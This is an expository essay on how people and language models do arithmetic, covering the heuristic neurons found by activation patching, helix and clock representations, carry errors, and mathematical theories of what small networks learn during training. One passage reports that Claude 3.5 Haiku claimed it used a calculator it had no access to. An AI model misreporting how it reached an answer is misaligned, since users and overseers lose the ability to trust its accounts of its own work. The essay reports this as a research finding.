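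The psychologists Chen and Campbell replied in 2018 that the evidence gives no reason to abandon recall. They argue that times rise steadily until the total reaches 8, with no break at 4, and that recall can produce this rise because similar facts interfere with one another in memory. Thevenot and Barrouillet object that the break disappears only when sums to 9 or 10 are left out. Chen and Campbell had excluded these because sums to 10 are known to be unusually easy and sums to 9 might benefit from being close to them. Thevenot and Barrouillet also point out that interference should slow people down on all small sums, yet outside the very smallest ones, times hardly change for totals from 7 to 10. This is a fair objection to that model of memory. But any theory of recall in which some facts are stronger than others could produce an irregular pattern, so a break at 4 is weak evidence that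 people count below it.

Comparisons with multiplication, which most researchers think adults do from memory, have given mixed results. Thevenot and colleagues cite an experiment in which people added faster if they saw the plus sign 150 milliseconds before the numbers, as though it had started a procedure. Seeing the multiplication sign early did not help them multiply. By contrast, *Crossroads in the Learning Brain* describes a study by Grabner and colleagues that recorded electrical activity in the brain during both tasks. The recordings for small additions and multiplications were similar, although they should differ if people count to add and recall to multiply.

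The most direct objection to fast counting comes from testing people on new problems whose counting steps they have already practised. Logan and Klapp instead tested their participants on the half of the alphabet they had not trained on. Poor performance there would fit either account, since people would have neither memory traces for those problems nor much practice with most of the steps. In alphabet arithmetic, practice on B + 5 makes people faster at B + 3, and practice on C + 3 makes them faster at D + 2, but a reanalysis of earlier experiments with 172 adults found no such benefit for real addition.

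If practising 4 + 3 makes adults faster at that sum but not at 4 + 2, they are most likely remembering the answer. AutoCoP's equation could explain the lack of improvement on 4 + 2 without recall, because adults have stepped from 4 to 5 so often that the step may already take the minimum time. But then practice should not make them faster at 4 + 3 either.

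## Heuristics found inside language models that do arithmetic

Psychologists cannot inspect the rules a child uses to add, so they simulate a possible mechanism and compare its behaviour with the child's. Researchers can examine a language model more directly. A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a number. Nobody writes arithmetic procedures into it, but because researchers can read and alter every value it computes, they can look for the procedures it has learned and list what they find.

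The best-known list of this kind is the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues described in 2024. They concluded that language models do arithmetic neither with a general algorithm, such as column addition, nor by memorising answers. Later researchers have found similar heuristics but disagree about whether these are separate rules or parts of something more orderly.

### Finding the neurons that matter

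Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each problem consisted of four tokens, such as "226", "−", "68" and "=". The model had to give the whole answer as the next token, so it could not write out any working.

To find the parts of a model that produce the answer, they used activation patching:

1. They ran the model on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and stored the values that each component computed.
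2. They ran it on 226 − 68, but replaced one component's values with the stored ones.
3. They measured how far the probability of the right answer, 158, fell and how far that of 38, the answer to the other problem, rose.

A large change means that the component matters for the calculation. A few components called attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the problem, where later layers work out the answer. These layers contain thousands of units called neurons, most of which hardly matter. In Llama3-8B, the researchers kept about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, and set the others in those layers to their average values, and the model still produced correct answers. This gave 3,200 important neurons for each arithmetic operation, spread over 16 layers.

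### How small contributions add up to 158

Nikankin and colleagues then plotted how strongly each important neuron responds to different pairs of numbers. One neuron responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68. Others respond when the first number is even, when the answer has a 5 in the tens place, or when the two numbers are equal.

When a neuron is active, it multiplies its fixed output weights by its activation and adds the result to the model's internal state. This raises the scores, or logits, of some answers. For example, the neuron for answers between 150 and 180 raises the logits of numbers in that range. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often supply information for later layers instead.

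The model turns the logits into probabilities with UMA's formula for choosing a rule, with answers in place of rules, logits in place of activations, and *g* set to 1. In an invented example, three heuristics apply to 226 − 68. All logits start at 0, and each heuristic adds 5 to the logit of every number from 0 to 999 that matches it.

| Active heuristics | Numbers that match all of them | Probability of 158 |
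|---|---|---|
| Answer between 150 and 180 | 31 | 3% |
| The same, and answer ends in 8 | 3 | 26% |
| The same, and answer between 130 and 160 | 1 | 91% |

No single one of the three heuristics identifies 158, but their sum strongly favours it. In the real models, many more neurons contribute, with different strengths.

### Testing the list

Nikankin and colleagues defined five types of heuristic to classify the neurons: ranges, remainders, digit patterns, equal operands and, for division, small sets of unrelated answers. They counted a neuron as implementing a heuristic if the heuristic covered at least 60% of the problems the neuron responded to most strongly. By this test, they classified 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation. However, they drew up the categories after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that this may impose human ideas on the model.

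Switching off neurons gives better evidence. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. The model still got many answers right because other heuristics also supported them, and because some neurons had not responded to every problem that fitted their description.

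In a second test, the researchers used each problem's numbers and answer to identify the heuristics that should apply to it. Removing neurons that implement those heuristics reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons that implement other heuristics. The list is most useful here because it lets a researcher predict which neurons a particular problem depends on.

The list of heuristics explains the model's mistakes less well. The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than the ones it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected it to fail on problems that too few heuristics covered. But on the problems it got wrong, the matching neurons together added slightly less to the logit of the right answer. To predict errors, a researcher needs to know how strong the heuristics are as well as which ones exist.

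The labels also depend on how the problem is written. Naganna and colleagues found that a shared set of neurons in Llama-3 models handles equations, word problems and computer code. When a model solved a problem in one format but not as an equation, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. Only 31% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B received exactly the same heuristic labels in all three formats. A neuron can have several labels, and these overlapped considerably across formats, but the evidence that the neurons matter is stronger than the evidence for any particular description of them.

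### Separate rules or parts of an algorithm?

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argued that language models do have an algorithm for addition. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers below 100, and found that the models represent a number as a position on a line and on several circles. The position on a circle repeats every 2, 5, 10 or 100 units, depending on the circle. Together, the line and circles form a kind of helix.

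On the ten-unit dial, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 6 is at 216. Adding the angles gives 468 degrees, which is one full turn plus 108 degrees, the position of 3, the last digit of 13. The 100-unit dial and the line carry information about the size of the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this method the Clock algorithm, a name other researchers had given to a similar process in much smaller networks.

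They tested the idea by replacing a model's representation of a number with the helix they fitted to it. In GPT-J, the replacement had about 86% as much effect on the right answer's logit as the original representation. They also described the inputs to about 4,600 important GPT-J neurons with formulas based on the dials, and these formulas gave roughly 75% of the performance of the real values. But they could not isolate the step that combines two numbers' dials into the dial for their sum. They accept that the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods in use.

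The Clock algorithm and the bag of heuristics could be descriptions of the same neurons. For example, a neuron that responds to one position on the ten-unit dial would appear in the 2024 list as a heuristic for answers ending in a particular digit, such as 8. One that responds to part of the 100-unit dial could look like a range heuristic. The two accounts would then differ on whether the heuristics have a common organisation. If they do, neurons should mostly follow the periods of the dials, whereas a bag could contain any pattern that happened to help. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition even for cyclic concepts such as the months, where a cycle of twelve would seem more natural, and this supports a common organisation.

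Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, propose instead that models have a separate group of neurons for each column of digits. To test this, they ran a model on 347 + 231 = 578, but gave the units group the activations it had on 261 + 512 = 773. If the groups work independently, only the last digit should change, giving 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 69% for hundreds. In most of the other cases, the intended answer probably became more likely without becoming the most likely.

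Baeumel and colleagues suggest that some heuristic neurons are parts of these groups. For example, a neuron for answers from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group, and one for even answers belonged to the units group. They base this on a few neurons they inspected by eye. Their groups are far larger than those in the 2024 study, covering about 60% of the neurons in a layer, so many members may contribute very little.

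*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, reports a division of labour that resembles both accounts. The researchers used circuit tracing, which maps how features, or recognisable patterns of activity, influence one another and the output. According to Baeumel and colleagues, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds along two pathways, one that estimates the size of the answer and one that finds its last digit. A review of the paper describes a feature that responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. For 36 + 59, that last digit and an estimate between 88 and 97 would be enough to give the answer, because 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

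### Carrying and off-by-one errors

Separate groups for each digit don't explain carrying, which Baeumel and colleagues avoided in their main experiments. When they replaced the units group's activations with those from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 requires a carry, the model mostly changed its answer from 578 to 572 instead of 582. The units group therefore supplied the new digit but not the carry, which must depend on something else.

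Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation of carrying, based on how the model Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it needs to know what will carry over from columns it has not yet reached. Wen and colleagues propose that it estimates a "carry potential":

*Φ* = Σ *rⱼ* / 10ʲ

Here *rⱼ* is the total of the digits in the column *j* places to the right. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1.

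Wen and colleagues suggest that the model's estimate contains random noise, which matters most when the potential is close to a whole number. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, a potential of 1.51 would lead to a wrong carry less than once in a million times. A potential of 0.97 would cross 1 about 38% of the time, making the digit too large by one. The model's errors cluster where the potential is near a whole number, and language models often make off-by-one errors on long sums.

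Unlike the list of heuristics, this account predicts which problems a model will get wrong and by how much. But it concerns long sums that the model writes one digit at a time. Nikankin and colleagues studied answers that fit in a single token, and they noted that models that process each digit separately might work differently. So models could carry by rounding a noisy estimate in long sums and still use heuristics for shorter ones.

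### Choosing a strategy and summing heuristics

A child usually uses one strategy on a given trial, whereas in the language model all the heuristics that fit 226 − 68 act together every time, and the answer depends on their sum.

A single heuristic is not a strategy by Siegler and Jenkins's definition, because it cannot produce an answer by itself. A neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180, for example, leaves 31 possible answers. All the heuristics together are closer to being a strategy.

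The models of children also need a rule for choosing among strategies that differ in speed and accuracy. But a language model runs the same layers in the same order for every one-token answer, whichever heuristics apply, so it has no slower backup strategy when the heuristics give an uncertain result. Its logits for a particular problem are also the same each time, so random sampling can change the answer but not the method.

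Retrieval by spreading activation in ACT-R is a better human comparison, because both it and the language model combine several weak sources of support for a single answer. The likeness is limited because an ACT-R model retrieves a stored fact, whereas the 2024 study did not find individual neurons that each stored a complete problem and its answer.

Siegler could separate children's strategies by sorting their trials. Sorting a language model's answers would not separate its heuristics, since many of them contribute to every answer, so researchers have to intervene inside the network.

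A model's own account of its method may not show how it reached an answer. In a study by Anthropic, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to work out the cosine of 23,423. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. Circuit tracing found no sign of a real calculation, but the researchers add that their method could have missed a calculation.

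A language model that writes out its working might still choose among strategies as people do, for example by breaking up a multiplication in one of several ways. The experiments on one-token answers do not test this.

### When the heuristics appear in training

Nikankin and colleagues also examined how the heuristics develop. They used Pythia-6.9B because its developers had published checkpoints from throughout training. The final checkpoint is from step 143,000, where a step is one update of the network's weights. They worked back from there in intervals of 10,000 steps to step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint at which the model did reasonably well at arithmetic.

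They found that the final set of heuristics builds up gradually. Some of the neurons already had their final role at step 23,000, and this share grew over the rest of training. Each intermediate checkpoint also contained heuristic neurons that later lost their role, but on average, the neurons that would remain in the final set accounted for 79% of the heuristics' total contribution to accuracy.

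The researchers then checked whether the model had first used some other method, which the heuristics later replaced. At each checkpoint, removing 25 heuristic neurons per layer that matched a problem brought accuracy close to zero. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced accuracy much less. If another method had been producing the answers, accuracy should have fallen less when the matching neurons were removed. The heuristics were therefore the main source of correct answers from step 23,000 onwards.

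Pythia-6.9B may still have used a different mechanism before training step 23,000, when it was too poor at arithmetic for the same analysis. It also remained weak at arithmetic, so stronger models may develop differently. At the end of training, it was right on only 43% of the problems overall and 4% of the subtractions. Its 75% on division overstates its ability, because half of the division problems have the answer 0 when the remainder is ignored.

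Nikankin and colleagues tracked when the heuristics appear during training, but they did not derive why training produces these heuristics and not others. For example, they did not work out from the training text and the weight-update rule that a neuron for answers between 150 and 180 would form. Siegler and Jenkins similarly recorded the sessions in which children began to use min. SCADS, by contrast, is an attempt to generate that change. Researchers have since done the same for the solutions of some much smaller networks.

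### Following features from one checkpoint to the next

Checking whether the same neuron keeps the same role can miss a heuristic that moves to other neurons or is spread across many. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training a crosscoder, a separate network that describes the activity of several checkpoints with one shared set of features. Each feature has a strength at each checkpoint, and the crosscoder's training pushes that strength towards zero wherever the feature is absent. A graph of the strengths shows when a feature forms and whether it lasts.

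Ge and colleagues applied crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-160M, from step 0 to step 143,000. Most of the features that training produced began to form around step 1,000, and most then lasted a long time. Simple features tended to appear first. Features that respond to the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that help continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In a sample of 100 features, more complex ones tended to peak later, though the correlation was only 0.31.

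The researchers tested the features' effects on grammar, repeated sequences and names, but not on arithmetic. Their results still suggest that the 2024 analysis began late, since many of the features the heuristics depend on could have formed in the first 23,000 steps. Features also changed direction sharply around step 1,000 and shifted slowly afterwards, so following individual neurons may give an incomplete history. A crosscoder that covered arithmetic problems could fill in much of this history, but it wouldn't explain why the heuristics developed.

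### Changing the training to see what forms

Experiments that change a network's training come closer to explaining why particular features form. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained many language models of about 300 million parameters to find out where the periods of 2, 5 and 10 come from. They found these periods in every model they examined, and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. A visible period does not mean that the model has information it can easily use, so they tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from the model's representation of it. They scored the classifier from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect accuracy).

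| Training | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 85 |
| At most one number in each sequence of text | 45 |
| Numbers exchanged between texts | 29 |
| Each number replaced at random, with overall frequencies unchanged | About 0 |
| Ordinary text, but with an older type of network (an LSTM) | About 0 |

The model therefore learns the last digit partly from the words around a number and partly from other numbers nearby. The frequency of each number is not enough. The network's design also matters, although the LSTM succeeded too once Fu and colleagues added connections that let information skip layers. In the ordinary model, the periodic patterns and the classifier's accuracy both grew smoothly during training, much as the heuristics in Pythia-6.9B developed gradually.

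Fu and colleagues also trained networks only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits and the network processed them three digits at a time, it reliably learned remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. When every number fitted in a single token, what the network learned varied with the update rule and the random starting point. When the numbers were written in base 15, it learned remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead. These experiments identify conditions that determine how a network represents numbers, but they do not yet make it possible to predict which heuristic neurons it will build from those representations.

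## Small networks whose solutions can be derived from their training

For some networks much smaller than language models, researchers can work out mathematically what training will produce. Given the training data, the architecture, the update rule and an assumption about the starting weights, they can derive which components the network will use to solve its task and, in some cases, the order in which it will learn them.

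### Strong patterns before weak ones

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a network with two layers of weights in which each unit only adds up its weighted inputs. Such a network is linear, so one layer could compute anything that its two layers can. Learning is more complicated with two layers than with one, because the effect of changing a weight in one layer depends on the weights in the other.

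In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) used the same theory to explain how a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In a version with numbers chosen for convenience, the two animals share four properties, such as being able to move, that neither plant has, and the two plants share four that neither animal has. Each of the four living things also has one property of its own, such as the canary's ability to fly.

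Singular value decomposition splits this table of items and properties into independent components. Each component has a strength, *s*, that measures how much of the table it accounts for. One component describes animals in general and another plants in general, and both have a strength of 3. The components that distinguish the canary from the salmon, and the oak from the rose, have a strength of 1.

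Let *a* be how much of a component the network has learned. It starts near 0 and rises to *s*. If the starting weights are small, it follows this equation:

*τ* d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

Here *t* is time and *τ* is a constant that depends on the learning rate. Learning is slow at first because *a* is small, and slow at the end because *s* − *a* is small. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

*a*(*t*) = *s* e^(2*st*/*τ*) / (e^(2*st*/*τ*) − 1 + *s*/*a*₀)

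If the network starts with a value of *a*₀ for a component of strength *s*, it reaches half that strength after a time of (*τ*/2*s*) ln((*s* − *a*₀)/*a*₀). When *a*₀ is 0.001, this is 1.33*τ* for a component of strength 3 and 3.45*τ* for one of strength 1.

| Time | Animals in general (*s* = 3) | Canary versus salmon (*s* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.33*τ* | 50% learned | 1% learned |
| 2*τ* | 98% | 5% |
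| 3.45*τ* | over 99% | 50% |
| 5*τ* | over 99% | 96% |

At time 2*τ*, the network has almost fully learned that a canary can move. But its outputs for the canary are 0.52 for flying and 0.47 for swimming, where 1 means that an item has the property. Saxe and his co-authors compare such errors with the false beliefs that children sometimes hold for long periods. Children also tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones.

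The order depends mainly on the data. For the canary–salmon component to reach half strength as early as the stronger one, it would have to start about 65 times larger. But the order also requires a second layer of weights. In a one-layer network that starts from zero, every component reaches half strength at 0.69*τ*, whatever its strength.

The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs and starting weights arranged so that the components do not interfere. Saxe and colleagues found that linear networks with small random starting weights still stayed close to the predicted curves. A nonlinear network trained on the same task did too, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the task.

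Even the exact solution does not determine what each hidden neuron does. Two networks can make identical predictions throughout training while spreading the same components differently over their neurons. A neuron-by-neuron description would differ between the two networks, even though the same derivation would explain both.

### Adding on a clock

Linear networks cannot learn modular addition, which is addition on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 8 = 5. Researchers usually replace 12 with a prime number *p* larger than 12, and train a network to give the remainder after dividing the sum of two numbers by *p*.

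Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used *p* = 113 and trained a one-layer transformer, a small relative of today's language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised these pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

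The network had learned to place numbers on dials, as in the Clock algorithm. On a dial of frequency *k*, the number *a* is at an angle of 2π*ka*/113, so counting from 0 to 113 takes *k* full turns. To add *a* and *b*, the network goes through these steps:

1. It converts both numbers into sines and cosines of their angles on several dials.
2. It combines these values, using the standard trigonometric identities, into the sine and cosine of the angle for *a* + *b*.
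3. It scores each possible answer *c* by the cosine of the angle between *c* and *a* + *b*. The right answer scores 1.
4. It adds up the scores from all the dials and favours the answer with the highest total.

A single dial cannot separate the answers well, because some wrong answer is always next to the right one on the dial and scores 0.998. But this wrong answer differs from dial to dial, so adding the scores from all the dials gives the right answer a clearly higher total than any other.

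The network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When Nanda and colleagues removed these, its accuracy fell to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. This account of the network is much more complete than any list of heuristics in a language model. But Nanda and colleagues also obtained it by inspecting the finished network, so it does not explain why training produced dials or why it led to those five frequencies.

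### Why training produces dials

One explanation concerns the margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and the scores of the others. Morwani and colleagues showed in 2023 that, under a particular penalty on large weights, the networks with the greatest margin use these Fourier frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) connects this result to ordinary training. While the weights are still small, reducing the usual training error is almost the same as increasing the average margin. The 2023 result does not describe how training reaches the greatest-margin solution.

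Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe that path for networks with two layers of weights that start very small. They divide the neurons into dormant ones, which are too weak to affect the output, and active ones. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. Each dormant neuron turns towards a pattern that would help to reduce the remaining error. The error itself hardly changes.
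2. One dormant neuron grows large enough to become active. The active neurons adjust together and the error drops sharply, which leaves a new remaining error for the dormant neurons.

The training error therefore falls like a staircase, with a new component at each drop.

Kunin and colleagues applied this to modular addition by representing each number as a shifted copy of one basic pattern. Any such pattern is a sum of waves of different frequencies, each with its own size. They proved that the best direction for a dormant neuron is a pure wave at the pattern's strongest frequency. Once the active neurons have learned that frequency, it disappears from the remaining error, and the next group of neurons learns the second strongest.

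They tested this with *p* = 20 and a pattern made of three waves of sizes 10, 5 and 2.5. Each wave accounts for error in proportion to the square of its size, so the three drops should remove 76%, 19% and 5% of the initial error. The network learned the waves in the predicted order, and its training closely followed the theory. The waiting times are harder to calculate exactly, but the theory gives a minimum. Other things being equal, this minimum is inversely proportional to the cube of a wave's size, so a wave half as large has a minimum wait eight times as long.

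Here too, the order follows from statistics of the data. But in most experiments on modular addition, including the one by Nanda and colleagues, each number has its own input unit. The basic pattern then contains every frequency at equal strength. If the network trains on every pair of numbers, nothing in the data favours frequency 14 over frequency 15, so any difference between them must come from the starting weights.

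The derivation also assumes neurons that square their input, training on all pairs, and groups of neurons that become active together. Kunin and colleagues have proved that their two-step procedure exactly matches ordinary training in the limit of very small starting weights, but only for a simpler kind of linear network. For modular addition, the evidence is a close fit in simulations.

### How a neuron gets its frequency

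He and colleagues explain how the starting weights break the tie. They also assume squaring neurons, very small starting weights and training on all pairs. At the start, each neuron's weights contain a random mixture of all the frequencies. For each frequency, the neuron has one wave in its input weights, of size *α*, and another in its output weights, of size *β*. The angle *D* measures how far the two waves are from the alignment that would produce correct answers. Early in training, the sizes change as follows:

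d*α*/d*t* = 2*pαβ* cos *D*

d*β*/d*t* = *pα*² cos *D*

A perfectly aligned frequency has a cosine of 1. One 60 degrees out of alignment has a cosine of 0.5, so it starts growing at half the rate, and one more than 90 degrees out shrinks at first. Training gradually brings all the frequencies into alignment, but each one also grows faster as it gets larger, so an early lead tends to widen. He and colleagues proved that if all the frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, the one closest to alignment will almost certainly dominate that neuron when *p* is large. Their simulations show that a larger starting size also helps a frequency dominate.

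They found this pattern in a network with *p* = 23 and 512 ReLU neurons, a more common type that outputs zero for negative inputs. After training, each neuron had a single frequency, and all 11 possible frequencies were present. If each neuron is equally likely to end up with any of the frequencies, each frequency should have about 47 neurons, and there is practically no chance that one would be missing. The network's overall mix of frequencies is therefore predictable, even though each neuron's frequency depends on its random starting weights.

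The derivation also predicts which wrong answers will score highest. If squaring neurons cover all frequencies and angles evenly, adding 5 and 9 raises the score of the right answer, 14. It also raises the scores of 10 (twice 5) and 18 (twice 9), but only half as much, so the network still answers correctly, with 10 and 18 as its second choices. The list of heuristics in Llama3-8B was less helpful in explaining errors.

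When He and colleagues held back a quarter of the pairs from training and used strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, the network first memorised the training pairs. By the end of this phase, it could answer an unseen pair such as 9 + 5 only if the training data contained 5 + 9. Its neurons already had dominant frequencies, with traces of others. Weight decay then removed the traces, and accuracy on the remaining pairs rose. Nanda and colleagues had likewise found that the dials formed before the sudden improvement, which came as weight decay removed what the network had memorised. A sudden change in what a network can do may therefore come long after the internal change that makes it possible.

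### Which frequencies survive

In many networks, only a few frequencies remain at the end of training. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examines which ones remain in small networks trained with *p* = 59, which allows 29 frequencies. Each network turned both numbers into embeddings of 128 values, then passed these through two layers of 100 neurons. Training used strong weight decay and 80% of the pairs. The random starting embedding contained all 29 frequencies, but only three to five remained after training.

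They created ten starting embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other starting weights and the choice of training pairs. The larger a frequency's magnitude in the starting embedding, the more often that frequency survived, with a correlation of 0.85. To test whether magnitude affected survival, they increased or decreased the magnitude of a single frequency before training. The frequency survived nearly every time when its magnitude was much larger than the rest, and rarely when it was much smaller.

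Frequencies were also more likely to survive if they shrank less in the first few steps, when weight decay made all of them shrink. A simple classifier could tell survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy using a frequency's starting size and its rate of change at the fourth step. But if four of the 29 frequencies survive, always predicting that a frequency will disappear is more accurate, at 86%.

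Ding and colleagues compare the frequencies to species that compete for limited resources. Networks kept more frequencies when their embeddings were larger and fewer when weight decay was stronger. But the frequencies also depend on one another. When the researchers kept only one of a trained network's frequencies, the network could not do the task. With two it still made substantial errors, and with three it made almost none.

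The choice of frequencies also affected how easily a network learned. When Ding and colleagues started a network with only the two frequencies that had ended up strongest in an earlier run, it learned the task with just those two, and faster than before. A network started with two frequencies chosen at random had trouble learning the task and ended with at least three, so at least one must have grown back from zero.

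Ding and colleagues also modeled training with linear equations in which the size of each frequency affects the growth of the others. They estimated the coefficients from their training runs, and the equations reproduced the course of those same runs well. The equations are a compact description of how the frequencies interacted, whereas He and colleagues derived theirs from the task and the update rule.

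### The same dials, different algorithms

The number of surviving frequencies depends on the architecture. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that simple networks with one hidden layer had learned roughly *p*/2 frequencies, essentially all of them, while one-layer transformers had learned far fewer. The network of He and colleagues, which learned all 11 possible frequencies, and that of Nanda and colleagues, which learned 5 of 56, fit this pattern.

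Training can also change what a network does with its dials. According to the same paper, earlier researchers had made networks learn very different methods for modular addition by changing the training settings. The networks already described use the same components in two different methods. In the transformer, each dial gives the right answer an equally high score for every pair of numbers. In the networks that He and colleagues analysed, a neuron's contribution also depends on the distance between the two numbers. It is almost zero when they are on opposite sides of the neuron's dial, so other dials have to make up for it.

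A researcher who listed only the frequencies could therefore miss a difference in the algorithm. To predict the algorithm, a theory has to include the architecture and settings as well as the task. Researchers have found Fourier frequencies across architectures, though. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found a small number of them in recurrent networks, which process their inputs one at a time.

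### Three levels of prediction

A derivation can predict what kind of components a network will learn, in what order it will learn them, or exactly which ones a particular trained network has. A derivation that succeeds at one of these predictions may fail at the next.

| Case | Kind of component | Order of learning | Exact set in one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear network | Independent patterns in the data | Strongest first | Derived for the network's predictions, but not for each neuron |
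| Modular addition, frequencies of unequal size in the data | Fourier frequencies | Largest first | Every frequency in the data, if there are enough neurons |
| Modular addition, equal frequencies, wide network | Fourier frequencies | The data set no order | All the frequencies, and under strict assumptions the frequency of each neuron |
| Modular addition, embedding with strong weight decay | Fourier frequencies, as in earlier work | Equations fitted after training | Only the odds that each frequency survives |

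The kind of component a network learns is the easiest to predict, because it follows largely from the structure of the task. The order in which it learns the components is predictable when some patterns in the data are clearly stronger than others. The exact set of components is hardest to predict when many solutions work about equally well. With 29 frequencies, there are 23,751 ways to choose the four that survive. Even a classifier that was right about each frequency 83.8% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 29 right in fewer than 1% of networks.

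Anyone with the starting weights, the data and the update rule can find the exact set of frequencies by running the training. A theory is useful at this level if it can predict the result from much less information. The analysis by He and colleagues comes closest, because in their simplified case a single angle per frequency is enough to predict which frequency wins in each neuron. Ding and colleagues show that prediction is much harder when frequencies share an embedding and weight decay removes most of them. Their survival rates describe many networks on average, much as UMA predicts how common an error will be among pupils but not which pupils will make it.

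### Beyond small networks and synthetic tasks

Researchers have extended these derivations mostly to other small networks and tasks with exact mathematical rules. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) builds on the theory of linear networks to analyse some networks with ReLU neurons. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) applies the two-step procedure of Kunin and colleagues to longer sequences of operations, with modular addition as a special case. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) covers tasks based on any finite group, such as combining rotations or rearrangements. In these tasks, mathematical objects called irreducible representations replace the dials.

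Kunin and colleagues also applied their procedure to a simplified transformer that learns to fit a line to examples in its input. It first learns the directions in which the examples vary most, and the theory predicts the drops in error well. But this transformer has only one layer and lacks the nonlinear parts of a real language model. Kunin and colleagues describe the restriction to two-layer networks as the main limitation of their theory. They also point out that training error does not always fall in visible steps, although a smooth curve could consist of many small ones.

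Some of the ideas may carry over to language models. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) proposes that these models arrange concepts in a hierarchy because of how often words occur together, which resembles the explanation of the canary and the salmon. Fu and colleagues' finding about the periods of 2, 5 and 10 roughly counts as success at the first level, but it comes from experiments and was not derived from the update rule.

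The theory of modular addition also has no clear equivalent of a neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180. Numbers on a clock have no largest or smallest value, so a network trained on them has little use for a rough estimate of size, which is useful in ordinary addition. To derive such a neuron, researchers would need to know which sums and other uses of numbers occur in the training text, and how the weights in many layers change together in response. The first may be as hard as the second because, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* points out, researchers can inspect every training example, but nobody has found a simple description of real data as a whole.

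## Can an account of training replace a list of heuristics?

Researchers can derive the dials of a small network from its training, but they have only a list of heuristics for a language model's arithmetic. Some researchers still think training is the better thing to study, because it is much simpler than the network it produces.

### The short recipe

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that a programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in under 100 lines of code. After training, the same network consists of millions of weights. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

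1. People can understand a complicated system only through a compact description of it.
2. The network's architecture, its update rule and the measure of error that training reduces all have compact descriptions.
3. A network trained on a complicated task has no known compact description. It may never have one, because most of what it contains is information about a complicated world.
4. Researchers should therefore, at least for now, try to understand how networks learn.

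Lillicrap and Kording support the third premise by comparing two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go perfectly, and any small set leaves out much that would improve a player's game. Recognising objects is more like Go. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no general principle implies these facts. Lillicrap and Kording think a short set of rules would also leave out much of how brains work, so they advise neuroscientists to study how the brain learns to work.

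Arithmetic is closer to tic-tac-toe, since a page of instructions is enough to teach column addition. So a network that adds could have a short description, and the small network that Nanda and colleagues studied has one. The arithmetic in Llama3-8B is harder to describe. Its heuristics belong to five types, but thousands of neurons contribute with different strengths, and nobody could rebuild the arithmetic from the names of the types. The third premise is therefore doubtful for arithmetic, but more plausible for most of what a language model has learned.

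The main objection is to the second premise, because the code produces nothing useful without data. Pythia-6.9B has 6.9 billion weights, and its developers trained it on about 300 billion tokens of text. Its complete recipe includes that text, so it is longer than the network. Lillicrap and Kording accept that nobody can convey the training data to another person in any meaningful way. They claim only that people can understand the principles by which data become a working network. That is reasonable, but someone who knows only the principles cannot say which heuristics will form.

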